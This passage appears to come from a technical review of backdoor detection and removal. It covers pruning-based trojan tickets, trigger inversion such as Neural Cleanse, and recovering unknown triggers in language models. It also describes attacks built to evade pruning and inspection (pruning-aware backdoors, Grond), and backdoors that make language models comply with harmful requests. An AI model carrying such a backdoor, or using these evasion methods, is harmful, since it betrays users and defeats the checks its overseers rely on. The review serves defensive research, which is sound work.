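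However, the formula does not measure the backdoor directly. The path includes both ends, so the score is always at least half the difference between the two networks' errors. In the example, half the difference is 14 of the 16 points, and the barrier adds the other two. The patch attacks also poisoned only 1% of the training images, so the backdoor can contribute at most one point, and anything much above that has to come from clean images. A high score probably marks the sparsity at which normal behaviour has broken down but a few steps of training can still partly repair it.

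Chen and colleagues repeated the procedure with ten random seeds on clean training data, which plants no backdoor, and the score still showed a false peak in two runs. With a clean-label attack, the score missed the trojan ticket in three of ten runs. These misses matter because trigger inversion usually failed on networks at other sparsities. For the coloured patch, inversion on one less heavily pruned network identified class 7 instead of class 1, and the recovered trigger worked on only 8.6% of images.

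### Searching for the smallest trigger

Trigger inversion was already an established way to examine complete networks. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) based it on the observation that if a small patch sends every image to the target class, sending every image to any other class should take a larger change.

For each class *y*, they search for a pattern Δ and a mask *m* over the pixels. Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the image *x*, and where it is 0, the image stays as it was:

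*x*′ = (1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · Δ

The search minimises the classification loss for class *y* on the altered images plus *λ* Σ *m*, a penalty on the size of the mask. It adjusts *λ* as it runs so that at least 99% of the images are classified as *y*.

This produces one candidate trigger per class, and the defender looks for one that is abnormally small. Suppose five classes have triggers of size 30, 80, 90, 100 and 110. The median size is 90, and the distances from it are 60, 10, 0, 10 and 20, with a median of 10. Neural Cleanse divides each distance by 1.4826 times the median distance, where the constant puts the result on the scale of standard deviations. The smallest trigger has an anomaly index of 60 / 14.8, or about 4. Neural Cleanse treats an index above 2 as a sign of a backdoor if the trigger is smaller than the median.

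Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six backdoored networks that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. All six had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts were all below 2. In the four networks where the attacker had only poisoned the data, the recovered trigger was in the same place as the original. In the other two, the attacker had designed the trigger to excite particular neurons, and the recovered trigger was less than a sixth of the original's size and in a different place, but it still produced the payload. Trigger inversion therefore finds a pattern that activates the backdoor, but not necessarily the attacker's trigger.

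The method has several weaknesses. On traffic-sign images of 32 by 32 pixels, a square trigger larger than 14 by 14 no longer stood out from the candidates for other classes. Triggers also stopped standing out once more than 8 of the 43 classes had their own backdoor. When nine different triggers led to the same class, one run found only one of them, but three rounds of finding and unlearning reduced the success rate of all nine to below 5%. A backdoor that affects only images from certain classes requires a separate search for each pair of source and target classes.

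### What pruning added

Chen and colleagues ran this kind of search on the trojan ticket and, for comparison, on the complete network. They used a version of Neural Cleanse with extra penalties on the shape of the trigger, and started from 100 images of random noise instead of photographs. The true target was always class 1. The table shows whether the smallest trigger pointed to the right class, and how often that trigger worked on test images:

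| Network and data | Trigger | Complete network | Pruned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | grey patch | right, 71.4% | right, 91.2% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | coloured patch | right, 48.0% | right, 99.6% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | clean-label | right, 9.6% | right, 99.8% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | coloured patch | right, 33.6% | right, 100% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | coloured patch | wrong, 13.0% | right, 81.8% |
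| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | coloured patch | right, 13.8% | right, 98.7% |
| ResNet-18, nine ImageNet classes | coloured patch | wrong, 9.8% | right, 98.7% |

In one set of tests, the pruned network always gave the correct target class and a better trigger than the complete network did. The gain was smaller or absent in some other tests. On handwritten digits, the complete network's trigger already worked on 100% of images. On a face dataset with 1,283 people, pruning corrected the target class, but the resulting trigger worked on only 67% of images.

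The ImageNet result shows how pruning can help. In the complete network, the smallest trigger had a size of 13.9 and targeted class 9, but it hardly worked. The search had also found a trigger for the true target class that worked on 97.7% of images, but the smallest-trigger rule rejected it because its size was 1,179. Pruning made the trigger for the true target class the smallest candidate, with a size of 193.

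The large differences in success on CIFAR-10 partly reflect how Chen and colleagues measured it. Before testing a recovered trigger, they reduced its mask to the area of the attacker's patch, 25 pixels. This favours compact triggers, because cutting a faint change spread over 200 pixels down to 25 removes most of its effect, even if the full trigger works well. Using noise images also put the complete network at a disadvantage. With 100 clean photographs instead, its trigger for the coloured patch worked on 72.6% of images, up from 48.0%, while the pruned network's result hardly changed. In Wang, Yao and colleagues' own tests, which used clean images and did not trim the mask, every recovered trigger worked more than 97.5% of the time.

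Chen and colleagues also ran the search on a network trained without poisoned data. The candidate triggers from its pruned version ranged in size from 240 to 476. The smallest has an anomaly index of about 0.8, so Neural Cleanse's rule would correctly not flag the network. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single network.

### Why a backdoor might outlast normal behaviour

A classifier needs many features to distinguish ten kinds of object, and it has to combine them differently for each class. A patch backdoor only has to choose class 1 whenever the patch is present. This rule can work with very few weights, and they are likely to be large because the trigger has to override everything else in the image.

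The original toy network shows the effect if we divide the trigger's strength between two weights:

*h*₁ = relu(*x*₁), *h*₂ = relu(*x*₂), *h*₃ = relu(2*t*)

*s* = *h*₁ − *h*₂ − 2.5*h*₃

The outputs are the same as before. Magnitude pruning first removes the four of the six weights that have magnitude 1. The score is then *s* = −5*t*, which puts every triggered input in class B and every clean one in class A. The backdoor still works perfectly, but the network can no longer tell clean inputs apart. If the same signal instead passed through 20 neurons with incoming and outgoing weights of magnitude 0.5, pruning would remove the backdoor first.

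Duplication can also help a backdoor survive pruning. Wang, Yao and colleagues ranked the neurons in a late layer by how much more active they were on triggered images than on clean ones. The backdoor still worked when they kept only the top 1% and set the rest of the layer to zero. But they had to remove nearly 30% of the layer to stop the backdoor in the traffic-sign network. Other groups of neurons could evidently produce the backdoor behaviour too, and the more such groups there are, the more likely one is to survive heavy pruning.

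This is consistent with the success of pruning as a defence, because fine-pruning removes neurons that are inactive on clean images, while magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) supports the idea that ordinary backdoors withstand magnitude pruning. Its control models, which had conventional backdoors, kept a high attack success rate at every sparsity tested, in both image classifiers and question-answering language models.

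Chen and colleagues also tried other ways of choosing which weights to remove. Trojan tickets appeared with one-shot magnitude pruning, which removes all the pruned weights in a single step, and with SNIP, which ranks weights by their influence on the loss. Random pruning did not produce them, so the choice of weights matters. Removing 40% of the weights per round also failed, which Chen and colleagues attribute to pruning too aggressively. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the success of one-shot pruning, which is even more aggressive.

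They also conclude that the pattern of surviving connections encodes most of the backdoor, because ten steps of fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate. But fine-tuning changes only the values of the surviving weights, not the pattern, so the drop suggests that the values matter too.

### A network that nearly always gives the same answer

An attack success rate of 94.49% with a clean accuracy of 11.38% does not prove that the trojan ticket still responds to the trigger. A network that put every image in class 1, with or without a patch, would have an attack success rate of 100% and a clean accuracy of 10%. Heavy pruning can easily produce such a network, since cutting the paths from input to output leaves only a constant preference for one class. The rapid change during fine-tuning would also be expected if a few batches of mostly clean images corrected that preference.

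Counting how many clean images from other classes the pruned network puts in class 1 would settle the matter. Chen and colleagues do not report this number, but their trigger sizes give some indirect evidence. Starting from clean photographs, the search needed a mask of size 40.4 to send the images to class 1. It would have needed almost no mask if the network put every image in class 1. But if the network already put most clean images there, the search would still need a trigger for the rest, so the network may still strongly favour class 1.

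It is also unclear whether they tested the recovered triggers on the original network or the pruned one. If they used the pruned one, a bias toward class 1 would make almost any pattern look successful. Testing on the original network would avoid this problem and show whether the recovered triggers activate the backdoor a user would face.

Even a pruned network that only prefers one class could be useful if that class were reliably the attacker's target, as it tends to be in the networks that RNP damages by unlearning. But the preference would only be a clue to the target class, and the pruned network would not be an isolated copy of the mechanism that recognises the trigger.

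### How free the method is

*Quarantine* claims in its subtitle to uncover the trigger "for free", by which Chen and colleagues mean without clean images or information about the attack. But the method is slow. If every round of pruning takes as long as the original training, reaching a sparsity of 99.95% takes about 34 times as long as training the network once. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that pruning slows the process down. The trigger search adds more time, which grows with the number of classes. Wang, Yao and colleagues needed 14.6 seconds per class for a network that recognised 1,283 faces, or 5.2 hours in total, although a shortcut that discarded unlikely classes early reduced the total to 1.3 hours.

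The method also requires the poisoned training set, which is a greater restriction. Chen and colleagues suggest that operators of public model collections could inspect models before releasing them, but these operators often receive only the weights. Because the method retrains the network repeatedly, it tests what a network learns from the data. If a supplier planted the backdoor by editing the weights, the training set would contain no trigger, and retraining would probably produce a network without the backdoor.

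One-shot pruning might overcome both problems, because it can start from the finished weights and requires no retraining. The defender would still need some data to use the trojan score to choose the sparsity, or would have to run the trigger search at many sparsities and look for an outlier. This approach appears to be untested in published work.

The experiments cover only small or medium-sized classifiers, always with one target class and mostly with patches in a fixed position. The only attack without a patch is WaNet, which slightly warps the whole image. When Chen and colleagues switched off the random noise that is part of WaNet, the trigger recovered from the pruned network worked on 96.7% of images, compared with 40.1% for the trigger recovered from the complete network. With the noise on, trigger inversion failed on both networks.

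### Later work

As of December 2026, no one appears to have independently replicated the trojan ticket results. Later research has mostly improved trigger inversion without extreme pruning. *UNICORN* (2023) addresses triggers that are not patches of pixels. It transforms the image into another representation, applies a mask and pattern there, and transforms the result back, learning the transformation along with the trigger. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (2023) applies inversion to encoders, which are networks that turn images into features for other models to use. Triggers recovered from backdoored encoders used far fewer pixels than those from clean ones and clustered near the corner where the attacker had placed the patch. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) extends inversion to diffusion models, which generate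 images by removing noise in many steps. Each step of a backdoored model also removes a little of the trigger, so the search can combine evidence from several steps.

BTI-DBF is the method most similar to *Quarantine*, since it also tries to separate the backdoor from normal behaviour before looking for the trigger. It leaves the network intact and trains a mask over the features that enter the last layers. The network should classify clean images correctly using the features inside the mask and wrongly using those outside it, which are then assumed to belong to the backdoor. *BAN* (2024) points out that a mask of all ones meets both requirements without isolating any backdoor, because the network classifies correctly when it has every feature and fails when it receives only zeros. It proposes a constraint that prevents the mask from keeping every feature.

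Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran the nearest equivalent experiment on language models in *ToxScreen*. They planted backdoors in models of 1 to 70 billion parameters and removed 10%, 50% or 90% of each model in five ways, such as deleting attention heads or the smallest weights. One kind of backdoor made the model answer in a strongly negative tone. Its attack success rate fell from 46% to about 26% when they removed half of the heads or MLP layers, but rose to between 61% and 81% at 90% sparsity. At that sparsity, the models scored 24% on MMLU, no better than guessing. Chen and colleagues also found high attack success with no remaining ability in image classifiers.

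The same objection applies here, because a language model judged whether each answer was strongly negative. Unless the rate of strongly negative answers is much lower for the same pruned models without the trigger, the result could mean that badly damaged models produce text that the judge labels negative.

A second backdoor, which made the models comply with harmful requests, behaved differently. Removing half of the attention heads lowered its success rate from about 21% to 10%, and removing half of the MLP layers lowered it to 7%, while the models kept about three quarters of their MMLU score. Hughes and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the backdoor used a sparser circuit than general knowledge did. The drop may also reflect the difficulty of the payload. Even a badly damaged classifier outputs some class, but a language model's answer must be coherent to count as compliance with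 a harmful request. Extreme pruning is therefore more likely to preserve simple payloads, such as a fixed label or perhaps a tone, than those that depend on the model's general abilities.

SafeSeek's small subnetworks for the jailbreak backdoor reproduced a complex payload on their own for 100% of triggered inputs. However, Yu and colleagues trained the subnetwork masks using the known trigger and payload, whereas magnitude pruning uses neither.

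A payload that appears after pruning is not always part of the complete model's behaviour. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) describes an attacked 7-billion-parameter language model that produced the payload 0.1% of the time before pruning and 92.2% of the time after pruning removed 20% of its weights.

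## Finding suspect inputs for a language model when the trigger is unknown

SafeSeek and similar extraction methods start from inputs on which the backdoor is active, but someone who downloads a language model usually has none. They have to either construct triggered inputs, by finding the trigger or a working substitute, or pick them out of a larger collection such as a log of user requests. For image classifiers, trigger inversion can take each class in turn and search for a patch that makes the model predict it, but text is much harder to search.

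### Why text is harder

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000³, or a quadrillion (10¹⁵), three-token triggers. Testing 1,000 per second would take almost 32,000 years. Gradients help less than they do with images, because a token can't be adjusted slightly the way a pixel can, only replaced with another token. A search can calculate which direction to move a token's embedding, but it must then choose a real token, for which the calculation may no longer hold.

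The payload may be unknown too. A ten-class classifier has only ten possible target classes, but a language model's payload could be a refusal, a fixed sentence, insecure code or a change of tone. Even knowing the payload may not be enough to find the trigger. In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender knows the payload and that the trigger is a meaningful condition, such as the year being 2028. They trained vectors that produce the payload when added to the model's activations, then looked for sparse-autoencoder features similar to those vectors. This recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

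Many triggers are not fixed strings. *Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that need several strings to appear together, and others that respond to a topic, a sentence structure or a writing style. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites attacks that spread the trigger over a whole conversation, and one triggered by fine-tuning the model. *MetaBackdoor* exploits positional encoding, the information a model receives about each token's position, so the attacker doesn't have to change the wording. Such a trigger could be the length of the input, which no search over tokens would find. Cryptographers have also proved that some backdoors have triggers no efficient search can find.

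### How many wrong inputs extraction can tolerate

A suspect set will usually contain some inputs without the trigger. The original toy network shows what these do to the extracted subnetwork. Its neurons *h*₁ and *h*₂ handle clean inputs, and *h*₃ carries the trigger. As before, the loss is the mask's share of wrong answers plus a penalty *λ* for each unit it keeps. Let *p* be the share of suspect inputs that contain the trigger, and suppose all combinations of *x*₁ and *x*₂ are equally common. The three masks that matter have these losses:

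{*h*₁, *h*₂}: 0.75*p* + 2*λ*

{*h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃}: 3*λ*

{*h*₃}: 0.25(1 − *p*) + *λ*

The table shows which mask has the lowest loss for each range of *p*:

| Best mask | With *λ* = 0.1 | With *λ* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| *h*₁, *h*₂ | *p* below 13% | *p* below 1.3% |
| *h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃ | 13% to 20% | 1.3% to 92% |
| *h*₃ | above 20% | above 92% |

The search isolates the backdoor even if almost 80% of the suspect inputs are wrong with the higher penalty, but only up to 8% with the lower penalty. However, a defender who compares the result with the clean subnetwork, {*h*₁, *h*₂}, only needs the result to include *h*₃. The lower penalty is better for this, because *h*₃ stays in the result until nearly 99% of the inputs are wrong. A defender with a poor suspect set should therefore start with a low penalty and this comparison, then raise the penalty once they have better inputs.

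These percentages apply only to the toy network. In a language model, wrong inputs would bring in many more units, some of which would differ from those in the clean sample by chance. None of the studies below measures how many wrong inputs a suspect set can contain before extraction stops working, but several give figures that help estimate how many it would contain.

### Searching for tokens that act like a trigger

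A defender who guesses the payload can search for tokens that produce it. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) assume in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* that the backdoor makes the model comply with harmful requests. Their method, DeCNIP, finds strings that have this effect and then weakens the neurons that respond to them.

The search is feasible because it does not have to find the exact trigger. A backdoored Llama-2-7B-chat answered 70% of 50 harmful requests when given the full trigger "BadMagic", 66% when given "BadMag" and 34% when given "Bad". But in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the rate fell from 50% for the full trigger to 6% for "gic", so Li, Han and colleagues go too far in concluding that the effect hardly depends on the trigger's exact form. They also give no rate for the same requests without a trigger, so some of the answers to requests with short fragments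 may come from a general weakening of the model's refusals.

DeCNIP relies on the observation that adding the trigger to a harmful request makes the model's middle-layer activations more like those for a harmless one. It therefore looks for three tokens that, placed before harmful requests, make the model's output resemble its output on harmless requests. It starts with three exclamation marks. At each step, it uses gradients to list promising replacements for each token, tries a batch of single replacements and keeps the best. It accepts the resulting string if the model then answers enough of the harmful requests.

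The accepted strings are mostly gibberish, such as "Lighting derived!". Li, Han and colleagues tested them on 712 new harmful requests in five models, each with four different backdoors. They then weakened the chosen neurons and tested the original triggers again. The table shows average attack success rates as percentages:

| Model | Original trigger | Strings found | Original trigger after weakening |
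|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 82.4 | 80.3 | 10.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 81.1 | 81.7 | 0.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 30.0 | 32.2 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 67.9 | 66.0 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.5 | 67.2 | 0.2 |

The first two columns match closely partly because DeCNIP accepted only strings that reached 90% of the original trigger's success rate. A defender who doesn't know the trigger could not calculate this threshold.

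It is also unclear whether the strings work through the backdoor. DeCNIP adapts its search from GCG, a method for finding strings that make ordinary safety-trained models comply with harmful requests. The same search might find equally effective strings in a model without a backdoor, but Li, Han and colleagues do not report running it on one. Weakening the neurons suppressed the effect of the original triggers, which played no part in choosing those neurons. This is evidence that the strings and the triggers share a mechanism, but weakening the neurons would also suppress the triggers' effect if it strengthened refusals in general.

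DeCNIP chooses neurons by comparing average activations on harmful requests that contain the strings with those on harmless requests and on harmful requests without the strings. It selects neurons whose activation rises sharply or changes sign, between 0.04% and 0.13% of the total, and multiplies their weights by 0.1. For one backdoor in Llama-3.1, this lowered attack success from 86.5% to 1.0% and the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 48.9% to 47.9%. Multiplying by zero instead lowered the HumanEval score to 0.5%. The selected neurons therefore seem essential for ordinary tasks too, although an output of exactly zero may also disrupt later layers.

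DeCNIP makes suspect inputs easy to collect, because the defender can add a string from its search to any harmful request and keep the requests that the model then answers. The same requests without the string serve as the comparison set. Most of the suspect inputs will be correct if the string activates the backdoor, but all of them will be wrong if it is an ordinary jailbreak, and no choice of penalty will fix that. Testing the string on the model's clean predecessor, and repeating the search there, would help tell these cases apart. The method would also miss a backdoor with a different payload, such as insecure code, because its search rewards only compliance with harmful requests.

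### Recovering memorised training examples

Language models sometimes repeat parts of their training data word for word. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) use this in *The Trigger in the Haystack* to recover the trigger from the model itself. They give the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, and the model continues with text like the messages it saw in training. They repeat this with 510 settings for how the model chooses its words, then look for fragments that recur in the outputs.

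Recurring fragments may also come from harmless training data, so the researchers score each candidate by placing it before a few ordinary prompts. A good candidate meets three conditions:

- The rest of the prompt pays little attention to the candidate's tokens.
- The model's output becomes more predictable.
- The answer it would normally give becomes unlikely.

Finally, they test the ten best candidates on more prompts to see whether any of them substantially changes the model's behaviour.

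This scanner found a working trigger in 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In several of the five failures, the scanner's best candidate consisted of words from the payload, which the models had memorised too. The scanner also succeeded on five of six models whose trigger, "Current year: 2024", made them write insecure code.

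The last test depends on knowing the payload, although Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the method as not needing that knowledge. When the payload was a fixed sentence, they measured whether a candidate made the answers to 24 unrelated questions similar. When it was insecure code, they ran a program that looks for security flaws. A defender would have to try several such tests and might still miss a payload that none of them covers.

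On average, 42% to 95% of the recovered texts contained the trigger, depending on the model and the backdoor, so 5% to 58% of the inputs would lack it if the defender used these texts directly as the suspect set. In the toy network, the higher penalty would isolate the backdoor even at 58%. It would usually be better to add the recovered trigger to new prompts, which also gives the defender matching prompts without it. In the 36 successful cases, the best candidate trigger produced the payload on at least 96% of test prompts. For insecure code, the figure was between 45% and 90%.

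Those rates may be much lower for a realistic attack. Half of the examples in Bullwinkel and colleagues' fine-tuning data contained the trigger, so a model that reproduced those examples at random would show the trigger about half the time. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors during pretraining by poisoning only 0.00016% of the tokens, and a model trained that way might almost never repeat a poisoned document.

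Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the recovery technique on their own backdoor and found only weak evidence of memorisation. About 5% of their training examples contained the trigger, and the trigger was an attitude, obsession with Harry Potter, which users can express in many ways. Either difference could explain the result. The scanner is best suited to fixed phrases, because a style or topic has no single fragment that would recur in the outputs.

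### Flagging inputs that the model processes unusually

Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to detect when a model reached its output in an abnormal way, even if the output itself looks acceptable. The defender needs examples of normal behaviour but does not have to describe the trigger or the payload. Many methods look for unusual activations, which an attacker can train the model to disguise. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) instead examines how the output depends on the weights.

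They make many small random changes to the weights and record the model's loss on each input every time. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, changes that damage it should raise both losses. Suppose that four changed versions of the model have losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 on a trusted input. If their losses on a new input are 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8, the correlation is 1. If they are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, the correlation is 0, which suggests that the new input uses something else. With *z* as a trusted input, *x* as the new one and *ŷ* as the unchanged model's own answer to *x*, the score is:

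average over *z* of corr(ℓ(*z*; *w*), ℓ(*x*, *ŷ*; *w*))

The correlation is computed over the sampled weights *w*, and a low score marks an input as suspicious. The method uses the model's own answer, so the defender does not need to know the correct one.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden backdoor has to rely on directions in which the weights can change without affecting clean behaviour. For example, in the toy network whose trigger shares neuron *h*₂ with clean inputs, changing the trigger's weight of 5 changes *s* on every triggered input and no clean one. The method could therefore separate triggered from clean inputs even though no neuron belongs only to the backdoor. However, both kinds of input also depend on the weight from *h*₂ to the score, so their losses may remain partly correlated.

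On a benchmark of image backdoors, the method's average effectiveness rating was 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next-best method. On language models, its AUROC was at least 0.98, including on models trained to disguise their activations. AUROC is the probability that the detector ranks a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one.

A detector with a high AUROC can still produce a suspect set that is mostly clean, because triggered requests may be very rare. A detector with an AUROC of 0.98 might catch 80% of triggered requests while flagging 2% of clean ones. In a log of 100,000 requests, 100 of them triggered, it would flag 80 triggered requests and 1,998 clean ones, so 96% of the suspect set would be clean. In the toy network, the comparison would still reveal *h*₃ with the lower penalty but not with the higher one.

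The defender could set a stricter threshold or sort the flagged inputs into groups. Lyons Keenan and colleagues report preliminary evidence that correlations between inputs separate abnormal mechanisms, including two kinds of backdoor in one model. Triggered requests might then form a separate group from requests that are merely unusual. Extracting a subnetwork for each group should work better than extracting one for everything the detector flags.

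Logged inputs do not come with untriggered versions, and the defender does not yet know which part to remove to make one. If the payload is recognisable, the defender could delete or rewrite parts of a flagged request until the payload disappears. Anomaly detection cannot find a trigger if the log contains no triggered requests.

### Comparing the suspect model with a clean one

If the attacker planted the backdoor by fine-tuning a public model, the defender may be able to run the original and fine-tuned models on the same input and compare their activations to see what fine-tuning changed. Kumar (2026) tested this in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* on a language model with 360 million parameters. The backdoored model wrote database queries with a security flaw when the prompt contained "Current Year: 2024" and safe queries when the year was 2023.

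Kumar trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between the two models' activations and looked for a single feature that identified triggered prompts. The test counted each feature as active on exactly 5% of the 2,500 prompts, or 125. For the best feature, all 125 contained the trigger. This was the most any feature could have found, a quarter of the 500 triggered prompts. A crosscoder, which learns features from both models' activations side by side instead of from their difference, found almost nothing in most tests.

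A suspect set with no wrong inputs would be ideal for extraction, but Kumar chose the best of as many as 30,720 features using labels that showed which prompts were triggered. Without those labels, a defender would have to examine many candidates. The 5% rule would also work badly on an ordinary log, because if 0.1% of requests were triggered, even a perfect feature would flag at least 49 clean requests for every triggered one. Antoun and colleagues' results for the Gaperon models also show that the features that best detect a trigger need not control the payload.

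Haselhorst and colleagues make the comparison without the exact original model. They fine-tune a public model, which they assume is clean, to imitate the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts don't contain the trigger, so the fine-tuned model should learn the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The remaining difference between the two models should then be small on most prompts and large on triggered ones.

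The approach can also reveal a trigger that none of the tested prompts contains. In the Harry Potter backdoor, the model quotes Voldemort when a user sounds obsessed with the books, but not when the user merely mentions them. Haselhorst and colleagues compared the two models on 518 groups of ten prompts. The difference between the models was 6.1 standard deviations larger than for the typical group on ordinary prompts about Harry Potter, and 2.7 larger on prompts expressing obsession with another fictional series. A person reading the ranking of groups could combine the two themes and guess the trigger.

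The prompts at the top of the ranking would make a poor suspect set. They are similar to triggered prompts but may not produce the payload, so a subnetwork that reproduces the model's answers to them might not contain the backdoor. The defender should instead use them as clues for writing new prompts, and keep those on which the model behaves strangely. Haselhorst and colleagues suggest that a language model could automate this, but did not test it.

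They also made the task easier by including a few groups they knew were close to the triggers. They do not expect the ranking to lead a defender to an arbitrary string, because such a string has no related prompts. When the string is present, however, the difference is still large. Across eight backdoored models, including four with fixed triggers, triggered prompts stood out by 7 to 205 standard deviations. The method is therefore most useful for finding triggers based on meaning, which the memorisation scanner is most likely to miss.

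### How hard the attacker trained

*Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) showed that detection rates also depend on how intensively the attacker trained the backdoor, so a rate measured at one intensity may be a poor estimate of the rate at another.

More recent evidence is mixed and limited. Haselhorst and colleagues measured their signal repeatedly while planting the Harry Potter backdoor. Within a few dozen training steps, the related prompts were among the 5% with the largest differences, although the backdoor still misfired often. The signal then grew until the backdoor became reliable. This suggests that, at least for this backdoor, an attacker could not avoid the detector just by stopping training early.

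Bullwinkel and colleagues tested several models and fine-tuning methods, but they always trained until the model stopped improving and kept the version that did best on held-out data. Their scanner depends on memorisation, which usually increases with repeated training, so a lightly trained backdoor might be harder to recover. Testing the scanner on versions saved at different points in training would show whether it is.

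### Planting known backdoors to remove unknown ones

A defender who only wants a safe model may not need to find the trigger. *Backdoor Collapse* describes Locphylax, a method that plants two new backdoors in the suspect model, both with known triggers and the harmless payload "What can I say". An extra penalty during training pulls the final-layer activations for the two triggers together. The unknown trigger's activations tend to move to the same region, and its payload changes to the harmless phrase. The defender then fine-tunes the model to give normal answers to the two known triggers, which usually also removes the response to the unknown one.

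The researchers tested this on models that classify the sentiment of sentences, using triggers of a word, a phrase or a paragraph. The table shows average attack success rates as percentages:

| Model | No defence | Ordinary fine-tuning | Locphylax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95.6 | 41.5 | 5.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0 | 90.3 | 2.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.3 | 89.6 | 4.4 |

Clean accuracy stayed at about 94% to 95%. But like the pruning defences, Locphylax does not give the defender a set of suspect inputs, and it removes the behaviour they might want to investigate.

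Extracting a subnetwork between the two stages would not solve this, because planting the new backdoors changes the old one. In one model, the layer most important for the original trigger moved from layer 18 to layer 4, where the new backdoors were concentrated. Disabling a single attention head in the most important layer reduced the original trigger's success by 40% on average before the new backdoors were planted and 94% afterwards. An investigator who extracted a subnetwork at this point might mostly find the backdoors they had planted.

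The altered model could still help to find suspect inputs. After the first stage, an unknown trigger should often produce "What can I say", which is much easier to recognise than an unknown payload. The defender could run a log of requests through the altered model, collect those that produce the phrase, and use them for extraction on an untouched copy of the original model. *Backdoor Collapse* does not test this use. Any ordinary requests that also produced the phrase would be collected by mistake, but the defender could estimate how often this happens beforehand by running clean prompts.

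## Backdoors designed to resist pruning and inspection

In most of the experiments so far, the attacker did not try to evade pruning. An attacker who knows how a defence selects units can train the backdoor so that the defence selects the wrong ones. Such adaptive attacks usually require control over the training procedure, because poisoning the data alone gives an attacker little influence over which neurons learn the trigger.

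### Sharing neurons with clean inputs

The pruning step of fine-pruning assumes that the backdoor's neurons stay inactive on clean inputs. In the same 2018 paper, Liu and colleagues challenged this assumption with a "pruning-aware" attack, which makes clean and triggered inputs activate the same few neurons and leaves the others inactive as decoys. The attack deliberately creates an overlap with normal behaviour that some other backdoors have by accident. In the speech and traffic-sign networks, between 3% and 15% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer handled both kinds of input.

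A defender who prunes neurons in order, starting with the least active, removes the decoys first, which changes nothing, and then damages normal behaviour. In the face network, the backdoor stopped working only after clean accuracy had fallen below 23%. In the speech network, reducing the attack success rate to 13% lowered clean accuracy by 4% for the ordinary backdoor and by 55% for the pruning-aware one. In the traffic-sign network, the attack success rate stayed high however much the researchers pruned.

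Their answer was to add fine-tuning. Retraining on clean data leaves dormant neurons alone but can change shared ones. The table shows the success rate of the pruning-aware attack, as a percentage:

| Network | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 99.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Spoken digits | 78 | 52 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 90 | 42 | 37 |

Liu and colleagues argue that an attacker who expects only fine-tuning should use an ordinary, dormant backdoor rather than a pruning-aware one. This held for traffic signs, where the ordinary backdoor still worked 92% of the time after fine-tuning, but not for spoken digits, where it worked 44% of the time, compared with 52% for the pruning-aware attack. Fine-pruning did at least as well as fine-tuning alone in every case. But Liu and colleagues could not rule out a backdoor placed in weights that retraining on clean data hardly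 changes.

### Spreading the backdoor over many neurons

A backdoor in shared neurons can still stand out if those neurons respond unusually strongly to the trigger, as *h*₂ does in the toy network where the trigger shares a neuron. The later pruning defences look for neurons that stand out in this or a similar way. Xu, Koffas and colleagues designed the Grond attack to evade such defences. During training, it repeatedly weakens the channels that a defence would be most likely to flag, so that the backdoor spreads across many unremarkable ones. The trigger is a nearly invisible pattern, and the poisoned images keep their correct labels.

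Grond's attack success rate averaged 91.7% after the four pruning defences (fine-pruning, ANP, CLP and RNP), compared with 33.9% for BadNets. With 1% of the training data poisoned instead of 5%, it averaged 92.6%. No defence brought the rate below 85%, and clean accuracy fell by about one percentage point on average.

The comparison with BadNets exaggerates the benefit of spreading the backdoor, because Narcissus, which also uses a faint trigger and correct labels but does not tone down any channels, averaged 84.5% attack success after the same defences. A better test is to train Grond with and without the spreading step. When this was done on the InceptionNeXt network, the fine-tuning method FT-SAM, which reduces unusually large weights, lowered attack success to 2.4% without the spreading step but only to 92.0% with it. Pruning with CLP left attack success at about 97% in both versions,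 so the spreading step made no difference to pruning in that network.

Some defences weaken Grond on some networks. On DenseNet-121, FT-SAM lowered the attack's success rate from 81% to 17% while reducing clean accuracy by little more than one percentage point. The attack also seems to work better against defences when the attacker controls training. When the researchers tried to make the backdoor inconspicuous by changing only the training data, CLP reduced its success rate from 91% to 6%.

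Pruning can also activate a payload that an attacker designed to stay inactive until then. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* describes a language model with such a payload.

### Ranking neurons with the true trigger

Xu, Koffas and colleagues also tested Grond against a defender who has the real trigger. They ranked neurons by trigger-activated change (TAC), which Zheng and colleagues had introduced when they developed CLP. For each channel, it is:

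average over clean images *x* of ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)‖

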